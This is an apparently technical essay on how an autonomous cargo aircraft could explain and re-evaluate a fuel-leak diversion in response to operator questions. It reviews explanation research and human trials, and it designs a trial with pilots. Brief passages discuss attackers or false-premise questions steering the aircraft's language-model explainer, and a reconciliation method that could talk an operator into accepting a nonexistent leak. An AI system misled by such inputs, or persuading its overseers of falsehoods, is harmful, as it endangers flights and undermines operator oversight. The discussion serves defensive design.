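An operator can only supply missing information after finding out what the aircraft lacks. Caminada, Kutlak and colleagues built a demonstrator for this purpose and presented it at a 2014 conference on autonomous agents. *Scrutable Plan Enactment via Argumentation and Natural Language Generation* describes a drone that is supposed to return to base after taking photographs, but announces that it will fly to airfield B. The operator asks why it rejected the base, and the system replies that a malfunction requires an immediate landing. When the operator asks about airfield A, it replies that visibility there is too low for a visual landing. The operator asks a further question and learns that the system has not detected an instrument landing system at A.

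Each reply leads to the fact it rests on, so an operator who knows that A does have a landing system can see exactly what to correct. In Caminada and colleagues' proposal, the system would replan once that fact was added. The demonstrator could only explain plans prepared in advance, and operators had to type the system's symbols instead of English. The work therefore illustrates how questions could expose a missing fact, but it doesn't show that a drone would handle the correction safely.

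Research on model reconciliation starts from the same mismatch but usually resolves it in the other direction. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, define an explanation as a change to the human's model of the task. Suppose the robot's plan π* has the lowest possible cost in the robot's own model but not in the human's. The robot looks for the smallest set of changes that turns the human's model M_H into a model M̂ in which

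C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

Here C(π*, M̂) is the plan's cost in the changed model, and C*(M̂) is the cost of the best plan in that model. Every change must agree with what the robot already believes.

Their example is a wheeled robot called Fetch, which must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this thinks a step in the plan is pointless. The smallest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. This correction is enough for the plan to make sense to the person, even though the person's model still lacks the rule about crouching.

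This works well when the robot is right. In the fuel case, it could persuade the operator to accept a leak that doesn't exist, because the method treats the aircraft's model as the standard. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might instead negotiate in further dialogue, perhaps to change the robot's model, but they don't develop the idea. They also assume that the robot has the human's model in the same format as its own, which no ground station can supply. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the answer to "Why this plan?" also updates the person's picture of the robot.

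Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let the person and the system exchange arguments, and tested the approach both computationally and with human subjects, but their stated goal is still for the person to understand the system's decision. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes updating both the person's and the robot's models. A dialogue begins when the person interrupts or does something the robot did not expect, and a language model processes what they say to each other. This comes closest to what the cargo aircraft needs, but the operator and the aircraft might agree, wrongly, that a gauge is faulty while fuel leaks from the wing, so their conclusion must be tested against the sensors.

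If the operator's information conflicts with the system's existing knowledge, the software needs a rule for which takes priority. Rago and Martinez distinguish three settings in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*. When a developer is debugging a model, the developer's feedback should take priority. When a small group is evaluating a model, its feedback and the existing knowledge should get equal weight. Once a model is in wide commercial use, as in autonomous vehicles, existing knowledge should take priority, and designers can protect parts of it from any revision.

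The work is theoretical and concerns classifiers, but the sceptical setting fits an aircraft in flight. The aircraft can accept only part of a remark, for example by recording "That gauge is broken" as "the operator reports that the gauge is broken", which the estimator can weigh as evidence. Rago and Martinez warn that accepting only part of someone's feedback can introduce bias. If the software kept every remark in favour of a gauge fault and discarded every remark in favour of a leak, its estimated probability of a gauge fault would drift upwards, towards the answer operators usually want.

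### When the aircraft asks the operator

The aircraft can also ask the operator questions. *MINT* (Fang, Imani and Lan, 2026) describes a planner that asks a person yes-or-no questions about things it doesn't know. It builds a tree of possible questions and answers and uses a neural network to estimate how much the remaining uncertainty affects the outcome. If the effect is below a threshold, the planner continues without asking. In tests that included simple grid worlds, modified Atari games and a simulated rescue, it needed one to three questions per unknown object.

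A companion paper, *Reasoning Knowledge-Gap in Drone Planning via LLM-based Active Elicitation* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to a simulated drone looking for an injured person in a burning warehouse. Smoke covers part of the building, and the drone can't tell whether the smoke is safe to fly through. The software plans one route for safe smoke and another for dangerous smoke. If the two routes are nearly the same and score nearly the same, it does not ask a question. Otherwise, a language model writes the question expected to remove the most uncertainty.

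The drone succeeded in 77% of simulated missions without asking questions. It succeeded in all of them when it asked about every uncertainty, which took an average of 2.0 questions per mission, and when it asked only useful questions, which took 1.4. In 20 real trials, a drone had to fetch medicine from the right box among several. It succeeded every time when it could ask, compared with 35% for a planner that could not. The tasks were simple, and the person always knew the answer.

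In the fuel case, the two hypotheses lead to different airports, so the leak is worth investigating under this rule. Engineers should be careful about making the rule stricter, because if the aircraft ran a test only when that test alone could change the destination, it would run neither of its two checks. The trim alone leaves the probability of a leak at 0.33, and the probe alone would leave it at 0.17. Only the two together bring it below 0.05.

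The same arithmetic helps the aircraft choose a question for the operator. Suppose it has no backup probe. After the trim check, it needs evidence at least 9.5 times as likely with a gauge fault as with a leak. A report of false readings yesterday might be only three times as likely, which is too weak. "Can any nearby aircraft see fuel streaming from the left wing?" is a better question. If a "no" is 20 times as likely with a gauge fault as with a leak, that answer lowers the probability of a leak to about 0.024.

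### Confident operators who are wrong

The MINT planner assumes that the person knows the truth. When an answer arrives, the drone discards every possibility that conflicts with it, so if the answer is wrong, the drone keeps only possibilities that are consistent with the error.

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

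The car had correctly stopped, but a wrong answer led it to proceed. Treating the reply as evidence would have helped. Suppose the car put the probability of active signals at 0.90 and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.47 to 1, which leaves a probability of 0.32. With a one-in-three chance that children are boarding, the car should stay where it is and ask for a second look.

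The cargo aircraft should treat its operator in the same way. How confident the operator sounds should not affect the calculation. If the operator says "I'm certain it's the gauge," the explainer should ask how they know, because the statement deserves weight only if it has a source. The aircraft can use what the operator saw in this morning's maintenance report, but if the operator is relying on the trim, the estimator has already counted it.

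Deference can also build up gradually. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that warns a pilot when GPS disagrees with two other position sensors. The pilot can agree or disagree with the warning, and each disagreement makes similar warnings less likely. A pilot who wrongly dismissed several warnings could therefore train the assistant to stay silent. The designers limit this risk by allowing the assistant to learn from disagreements only when the error is moderate. If an error is large enough to threaten safety, the assistant always warns the pilot.

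Their formal analysis also showed that waiting for a person can be dangerous. The rules let an unreliable sensor stay in use if the pilot had disagreed with the diagnosis. When the modelled pilot did not reply, the system kept the unreliable sensor even though a reliable one was available. Ganeriwala and colleagues' design therefore lets the assistant switch sensors itself if the pilot does not respond within 5 seconds. The learning experiments used a scripted pilot with fixed preferences, so they do not measure how often real pilots would dismiss a valid warning. The lesson for the cargo aircraft is that an operator's silence must never count as agreement that the gauge is faulty.

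### Reversals, floods and false questions

Even correct answers can cause trouble if the aircraft acts on each one immediately. Suppose the probability of a leak hovers around 0.05 and the aircraft changes course every time it crosses that value. If each reversal burns 60 kg of fuel, three of them use up the 180 kg margin at A.

Setting a stricter threshold for turning back prevents most of this. The aircraft might return to A only when the probability of a leak falls to 0.03 or less, and divert again only when it rises above 0.05. The 0.026 from the trim and the probe passes this test, but 0.04 would not. The gap between the thresholds must lie below 0.05, because a gap above it would let the aircraft continue to A when its rule forbids it. Decision Maker similarly is not allowed to repeat certain actions, such as switching batteries, and can retry others only at intervals.

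Reversals also affect other people. By the time the operator asks about the trim, airport B may have cleared a runway. *Explicable Planning and Replanning for Human-in-the-loop Decision Support*, Kambhampati's project summary for NASA, proposes a planner that takes in human feedback while keeping track of its earlier commitments to operators. The aircraft could do the same by treating its commitments as soft constraints, with a penalty for breaking them. A slightly shorter flight would then not justify a change of destination, but a serious threat to safety would.

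A worried operator may send more questions than the aircraft can process. The gate already limits how often requests arrive, but a simple limit could block the one useful question in a series of repeats. The explainer should combine questions that need the same test and return the stored result if nothing has changed. Among the remaining requests, it should favour those that could affect the decision before A goes out of reach, which excludes a ten-minute test when there are only 300 seconds for discussion.

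A question's wording can introduce false information. "Now that the gauge has failed its check, why are you still going to B?" is a request for a reason, but it also contains the claim that the gauge failed a check. A language model might extract that claim and pass it on as a fact. The explainer should look for the check in the record and tell the operator if it isn't there. The gate should reject any request to set a probability directly.

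A malicious question is harder to recognise, because an attacker can phrase it as an operator would. The ground station should verify who is asking, and someone speaking on an open radio frequency should not be able to start a re-evaluation. If an attacker still gets through, the short list of permitted requests limits the harm. The attacker can make the aircraft read its backup probe but cannot choose the reading. Tests that burn fuel or change the flight path need tighter limits, because repeating them could do damage whatever the results.

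### The case for keeping questions out of control

Some designers will conclude from these dangers that a question should never affect what the aircraft does. Operators can already override the diversion, and it is clear who made an override and when. If the roll trim is good evidence, the estimator should use it on every flight, whether or not someone asks. Any software that lets questions affect decisions also has to be certified. Schumann and colleagues consider Decision Maker safety-critical because it links diagnosis to control, and the same reasoning applies to software that lets a question reach Decision Maker.

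Krarup and colleagues' contrastive method fits this view. It adds temporary constraints, so the person may learn from the comparison while the agent's model stays the same.

The point about the trim is largely right. If operators keep asking for the same useful test, engineers should add it to the estimator, and the question will become unnecessary. But they can't foresee every useful test, and some evidence exists only on the ground, such as a maintenance report or a call from another pilot. Without a way to reopen the hypothesis, an operator who doubts the leak has to accept the diversion or override it. An override to A at the start would have had an 80% chance of breaking the reserve rule, whereas a question would have led to two checks first.

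An operator who asks a question also cannot expect the resulting test to favour A. Before the trim check, the aircraft had a 24% chance of finding the trim unchanged, which would lower the probability of a leak to 0.33, and a 76% chance of finding a change, which would raise it to 0.95. The weighted average is 0.24 × 0.33 + 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.80, the same as the probability before the check. This holds only if the figures for each test are correct and the software counts unwelcome results as fully as welcome ones.

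The objection is strongest for fast decisions, such as a climb to avoid another aircraft, when no question should reach the planner. For a diversion, a cautious first version could let questions start tests and update probabilities automatically, but require the operator to confirm any change of destination. After the probe reading, the explainer would report: "Leak now 2.6% likely. A is available for the next two minutes. Confirm return to A?" If the operator does not confirm, the aircraft lands at B.

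## What trials with operators have found

An explainer that meets its deadlines and gives faithful answers may still not help operators judge whether to override, so it has to be tested with people. Several groups have run trials with pilots, plant operators, air traffic controllers and members of the public, and their results conflict. Some of the best-known trials never included a wrong decision for participants to reject.

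### What a trial has to measure

Suppose the cargo aircraft makes 100 diversions, of which 90 are right. An operator who accepts them all makes the right call 90 times but catches no errors. A more sceptical operator rejects six of the ten wrong diversions and six of the right ones, and also makes the right call 90 times. Overall accuracy does not distinguish these two operators, so a trial has to report separately how often people reject wrong decisions and how often they accept right ones.

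It also has to record how long they take, because catching the error is no use once airport A is out of reach. Workload matters too, and researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration. The last measure is situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Researchers can freeze a simulation and ask factual questions, or ask people to rate their own awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes a study that used both and found a benefit with the factual questions but not with the self-ratings, perhaps because self-ratings reflect people's confidence more than their knowledge.

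Some researchers now collect most of these measures together. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) measured accuracy, speed, workload and how often people verified the automation's advice. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to compare how types of explanation affected performance, workload, trust, awareness and preference.

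Satisfaction and stated trust are much easier to collect than a record of what people decided, but they cannot replace it. Winikoff's user study of his contrastive explanations illustrates the problem. He analysed answers from 104 people recruited online, who read six short scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations of the system's actions, another contrastive explanations, and a third none.

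Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind raised trust significantly above that of the group given no explanations. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

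The systems in these scenarios were trustworthy, so more trust was appropriate. The same contrastive answer might also raise trust in a mistaken diversion, but the study did not test this because its systems made no mistakes. Participants also did not have to act on any explanation.

People preferred contrastive explanations in two scenarios and full ones in two others, and had no significant preference in the remaining two. In one scenario where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to throwing it in the air. Winikoff thinks that readers who had never expected the robot to throw the pancake didn't get the reason that interested them, that it was ready to flip. The cargo aircraft's explainer can avoid this mistake by letting the operator name the alternative.

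### Pilots who checked less

The trial closest to the fuel case tested a diversion planner. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline-rated pilots to act as ground operators and find landing sites for aircraft that could not reach their destinations. All but one of the pilots had more than 10,000 flying hours. Each worked under time pressure through six scenarios with six aircraft apiece, for a total of 432 diversions.

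NASA's planner recommended a runway for every aircraft. In a third of the scenarios, it gave only the recommendation and basic facts such as runway length. In another third, it added the chance of landing successfully at the first attempt, and in the rest it gave both that figure and the reasons behind it. The best available runway offered at least an 80% chance of this for half the aircraft and between 40% and 65% for the other half.

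The pilots' trust was lowest when they saw only the recommendation and highest when they also saw the reasons. They checked the weather or approach charts for 62% to 65% of recommendations without the success figure, but only 28% to 44% with it. When the recommended runway was good, they explored other airports for 74% of aircraft without the figure and 38% with it. When the recommended runway was poor, they kept looking at alternatives about three times in four, whatever information they were shown. They seem to have believed the planner's estimate of the risk, but not that it had found the best option.

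Adding the reasons to the success figure did not significantly change how much the pilots checked. If that holds for the cargo aircraft, "80% chance of a leak" could affect an operator's behaviour more than the evidence listed after it. The explainer should therefore mention the unused roll trim next to that number, not at the end of the list.

Pilots chose the recommended runway for 73% to 95% of aircraft, depending on the condition. The paper's summary reports that agreement rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant in the paper's own test. Only the level of risk had a significant effect, with pilots rejecting more of the high-risk recommendations.

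The reduced checking could be beneficial or dangerous, depending on how often the planner is wrong. In this trial, the planner always recommended the best option it could find, so pilots who accepted its recommendation unchecked lost nothing by the planner's own criteria. Sadler and colleagues could therefore measure the reduction in checking but not the extra errors it might let through. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that a check exposes 80% of the wrong ones. If pilots check 63% of recommendations, about 50 errors get through. If they check 37%, they make 260 fewer checks and about 70 errors get through.

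### Accepting a person who wasn't there

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) reports a trial that included wrong decisions by the drones. Participants watched recordings, each about 90 seconds long, of simulated search missions from the DroneResponse system. Short explanations appeared on the screen whenever a drone changed its behaviour. Each of 78 crowd workers watched one of five recordings, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

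In one recording, a drone mistakes an object on the ground for a person and starts to track it. Five of the seven experts believed a person was there. The crowd workers got 23% of the mission's status right in this recording, compared with 62.5% in another where a drone correctly recognised mist.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations worsened automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and ignore evidence against it. Their data cannot establish this, because every recording came with explanations and there was no comparison group. Some viewers may have been unable to see the mistake, since 10 of the 15 complaints about objects being hard to recognise in the video came from the recording with the false person. An operator who cannot read a graph of the roll trim would also be unable to see a mistake, so the explainer should state what the trim would look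 like with a leak and what it looks like now.

In two of the recordings, one drone correctly detects a person while another reports mist that isn't there. One recording used brief explanations and the other used detailed ones. With brief explanations, 64% of crowd workers understood both drones' actions, compared with 48% with detailed ones. Only about 16 people watched each recording, so the gap amounts to two or three people. Median workload was almost the same for brief and detailed explanations, at 86 and 84.5 out of 100. It was much lower, at 66 and 72.5, in the two recordings with a single event. The number of simultaneous events seems to have affected workload more than the length of the explanations did.

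The designers limited the text by showing a detailed explanation only when a drone's confidence was low. This rule fails when a drone is wrong but its confidence is high. In the recording with brief explanations, only two of the seven experts noticed that the mist was false. For the cargo aircraft, the amount of detail should depend on both the software's confidence and the harm a wrong decision would do.

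Time pressure probably increases over-reliance. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure decided faster when they saw the AI's advice before making up their own minds, but also over-relied on it more. People without time pressure did not show this pattern. The cargo aircraft's operator always sees the aircraft's decision before forming their own, because the aircraft has already turned by the time the discussion starts.

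### Controllers who found the agent's mistakes

Air traffic controllers in a British project used explanations much more critically. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two software agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and issues one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, plans the routes of several aircraft together.

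When controllers selected an aircraft, the display marked the "relevant" traffic, meaning other aircraft that restricted what the agent could safely do with the selected one. Controllers also judge which traffic is relevant in their own work, so they could compare the agent's choice with theirs. Falcon's display also drew the planned routes.

The controllers soon found misjudgements by Hawk. It had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind was catching up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, so closing one nautical mile would take five minutes, and the controllers considered Hawk too cautious. They also noticed that Hawk was still giving headings to an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation, and the display did not help them work out why.

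Falcon's fuller display showed complete plans, but the controllers found its behaviour harder to interpret. One controller described a growing negativity towards an agent that repeatedly failed to deal early with a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that an agent can lose controllers' trust by falling short of professional standards, even if it is safe and easy to understand.

These findings are preliminary and do not include a count of the errors that controllers caught and missed. They suggest that the display worked because it exposed a judgement the controllers were already expert at making. In the fuel case, the equivalent would be to show the fuel left on landing at each airport under each hypothesis, a comparison that any pilot can check. The loss of trust may also have been a good result. If controllers trust an agent less after watching it control traffic badly, the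 display has helped them to judge it correctly.

### Where the results conflict

The broader evidence favours explanation more than the drone recordings do. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, published up to January 2021, on automation that reveals its workings. Three of the studies in which people judged an agent's proposals found that people accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones. None found that decisions became less accurate. Only two of the 17 found a higher workload.

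This evidence is thin. Twelve of the review's experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Only five experiments measured awareness, workload and performance together. The benefits appeared mainly when people had to respond to proposals or step in, and the results were unclear when people only watched.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports opposite results from three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. In two of them, the displays showed what individual controllers and protective devices were doing, and crews responded faster to faults, detected more problems and found the work less complex. Their awareness improved only in the experiment where messages identified the failed equipment and explained why it had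 failed.

In the remaining experiment, software started up the whole plant and separate screens showed what it was doing. The crews' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews could not watch both the plant and the software, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. Like the start-up software, the cargo aircraft carries out a long task by itself, so its answers should appear beside the fuel readings and the map that the operator is already watching.

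"Transparency" also meant different things in different trials. Eight of the 17 reviewed studies used a model that divides it into what the agent is doing, why, and what will happen next. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) found that designers had put different information under the same heading, sometimes within one display. They think it is too early to call the model validated. If one team reports that explaining "why" helped and another finds no effect, they may have tested different content.

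The findings on detail may conflict because the tasks differed. *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* reports a trial in which people diagnosed faults in a spacecraft with an AI's help. They performed worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, which was also when the fullest explanations helped them most. The drone viewers, by contrast, had to follow several aircraft within 90 seconds. An operator with five minutes to decide about one doubtful fuel gauge is in a situation closer to the spacecraft trial. If the same operator were in charge of ten aircraft, the situation would be closer to the drone trial and the answers would need to be shorter.

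The content of an explanation matters as well as its length. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) tested several types of explanation on 286 people, including probability scores, decision trees and plain-language accounts. It highlights the benefits of counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result. This supports including "What would change your mind?" among the cargo aircraft's questions, but the finding may not apply to trained pilots.

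### Questions that could not change the decision

NASA's diversion trial came closest to letting operators question a decision while it was being made. Pilots could ask the planner to assess any other runway, which is much like asking "Why B rather than A?" The answer could change the pilot's choice, but the trial did not examine whether a pilot's doubt could lead the planner to correct itself. Two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand wanted to adjust how heavily the planner weighed factors such as crosswind.

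The people in the drone study watched recordings, those in Winikoff's study read about decisions already made, and the controllers observed Hawk and Falcon without directing them. These four trials therefore provide no evidence on whether re-evaluation helps.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, cites related work in which people who corrected an AI's policy while sharing control with it performed better and had a lower workload than with purely manual control. The review also warns that people may become less able to detect failures as autonomy increases. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, a person changed a drone's plan, but only by answering questions the drone asked.

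### A trial for the fuel case

To test re-evaluation properly, researchers should have licensed remote pilots each supervise a simulated cargo aircraft through 12 doubtful decisions, spread among routine flights. Four of these decisions should rest on a wrong diagnosis. In two, the aircraft diverts because of a leak that doesn't exist, and in the other two it treats a real fault as a bad sensor and flies on. The faults should involve different systems, such as fuel, oil pressure and the battery, so that pilots cannot reuse one solution.

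Onboard readings such as the roll trim can expose two of the wrong diagnoses. The pilot can detect the other two only by using information the aircraft doesn't have, such as a maintenance report handed out before the flight. Without this division, researchers might credit questions with a benefit that engineers could get by adding the trim to the estimator.

The other eight decisions are right, but two of them contain a trap. In those two, the aircraft correctly diverts because of a leak, but a frozen data unit makes the trim and the backup probe both look normal, so a re-evaluation will wrongly favour a return to A. The pilot can detect the trap because the time stamps on the readings have stopped advancing. These two cases measure over-reliance on the new feature.

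Researchers assign each pilot at random to one of three groups:

- **No answers.** The pilot sees the announced diversion with its short reason, and all the raw readings.
- **Answers only.** The pilot can also question the explainer, but the questions do not affect the aircraft.
- **Answers with re-evaluation.** A question can also start a test and update the probabilities, and the pilot must confirm any change of destination.

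All three groups have the same readings and documents and can override the aircraft at any time. Each pilot should stay in one group, because a pilot who learns from a re-evaluation that the trim can reveal a bad gauge will look at the trim from then on. NASA's pilots instead worked under all three of its conditions in turn, which needs fewer people.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|
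| Wrong diagnoses caught | Share that the pilot corrects while the right airport is still within reach |
| Right decisions kept | Share that the pilot leaves in force, with the two traps reported separately |
| Time | From the announcement to the pilot's last decision, within the 300 seconds allowed |
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index after each decision |
| Situation awareness | Factual questions in two extra scenarios that freeze halfway |
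| Distraction | Whether the pilot notices a second aircraft drifting from its assigned altitude |
| Checking | Which raw readings and documents the pilot opens |
| Trust | A questionnaire, compared with how often the aircraft was right |

Researchers should judge each decision by the evidence available at the time, not by how the flight ended, because a reckless return to A may turn out well by luck. They should also expect all three groups to do better in the trial than they would in a job where errors are rare, because pilots will become more suspicious when a third of the doubtful decisions are wrong.

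### How many pilots the trial needs

The main comparison is between answers only and answers with re-evaluation, because those two groups differ only in whether a question can affect the aircraft. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of wrong diagnoses that the two groups catch, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

decisions about wrong diagnoses. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

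Suppose that pilots who get only answers catch 30% of wrong diagnoses. This is a guess, loosely based on the two out of seven drone experts who did not accept the false person. If re-evaluation raises the share to 50%, then n = 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90 decisions per group. With four wrong diagnoses per pilot, 23 pilots per group might seem enough.

But four decisions by one pilot tell researchers less than four decisions by different pilots, since a careful person tends to be careful every time. If the correlation between one pilot's decisions is 0.2, the number required grows by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. Each group then needs 37 pilots. The total depends heavily on the size of the improvement:

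| Wrong diagnoses caught, answers only | With re-evaluation | Pilots per group | Pilots in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 142 | 426 |
| 30% | 50% | 37 | 111 |
| 30% | 60% | 16 | 48 |

Recruiting 111 operators is ambitious, given that NASA's trial had 12 pilots and van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues recruited 34 ship navigators for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*. Several simulator centres would probably have to share the work.

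Even 111 pilots may be too few to establish that re-evaluation is safe. If pilots given only answers wrongly overturn 10% of right decisions, a trial with 37 pilots per group could reliably detect a rise to about 23% but could easily miss a rise to 20%. Detecting a rise to 20% would take 59 per group, or 177 in total. These calculations assume eight right decisions per pilot and the same correlation. Returning to A with a real leak is more dangerous than diverting without one, so the full trial should have 177 pilots. A preliminary trial with 16 pilots per group could first test whether the assumed 30%, 10% and 0.2 are realistic.
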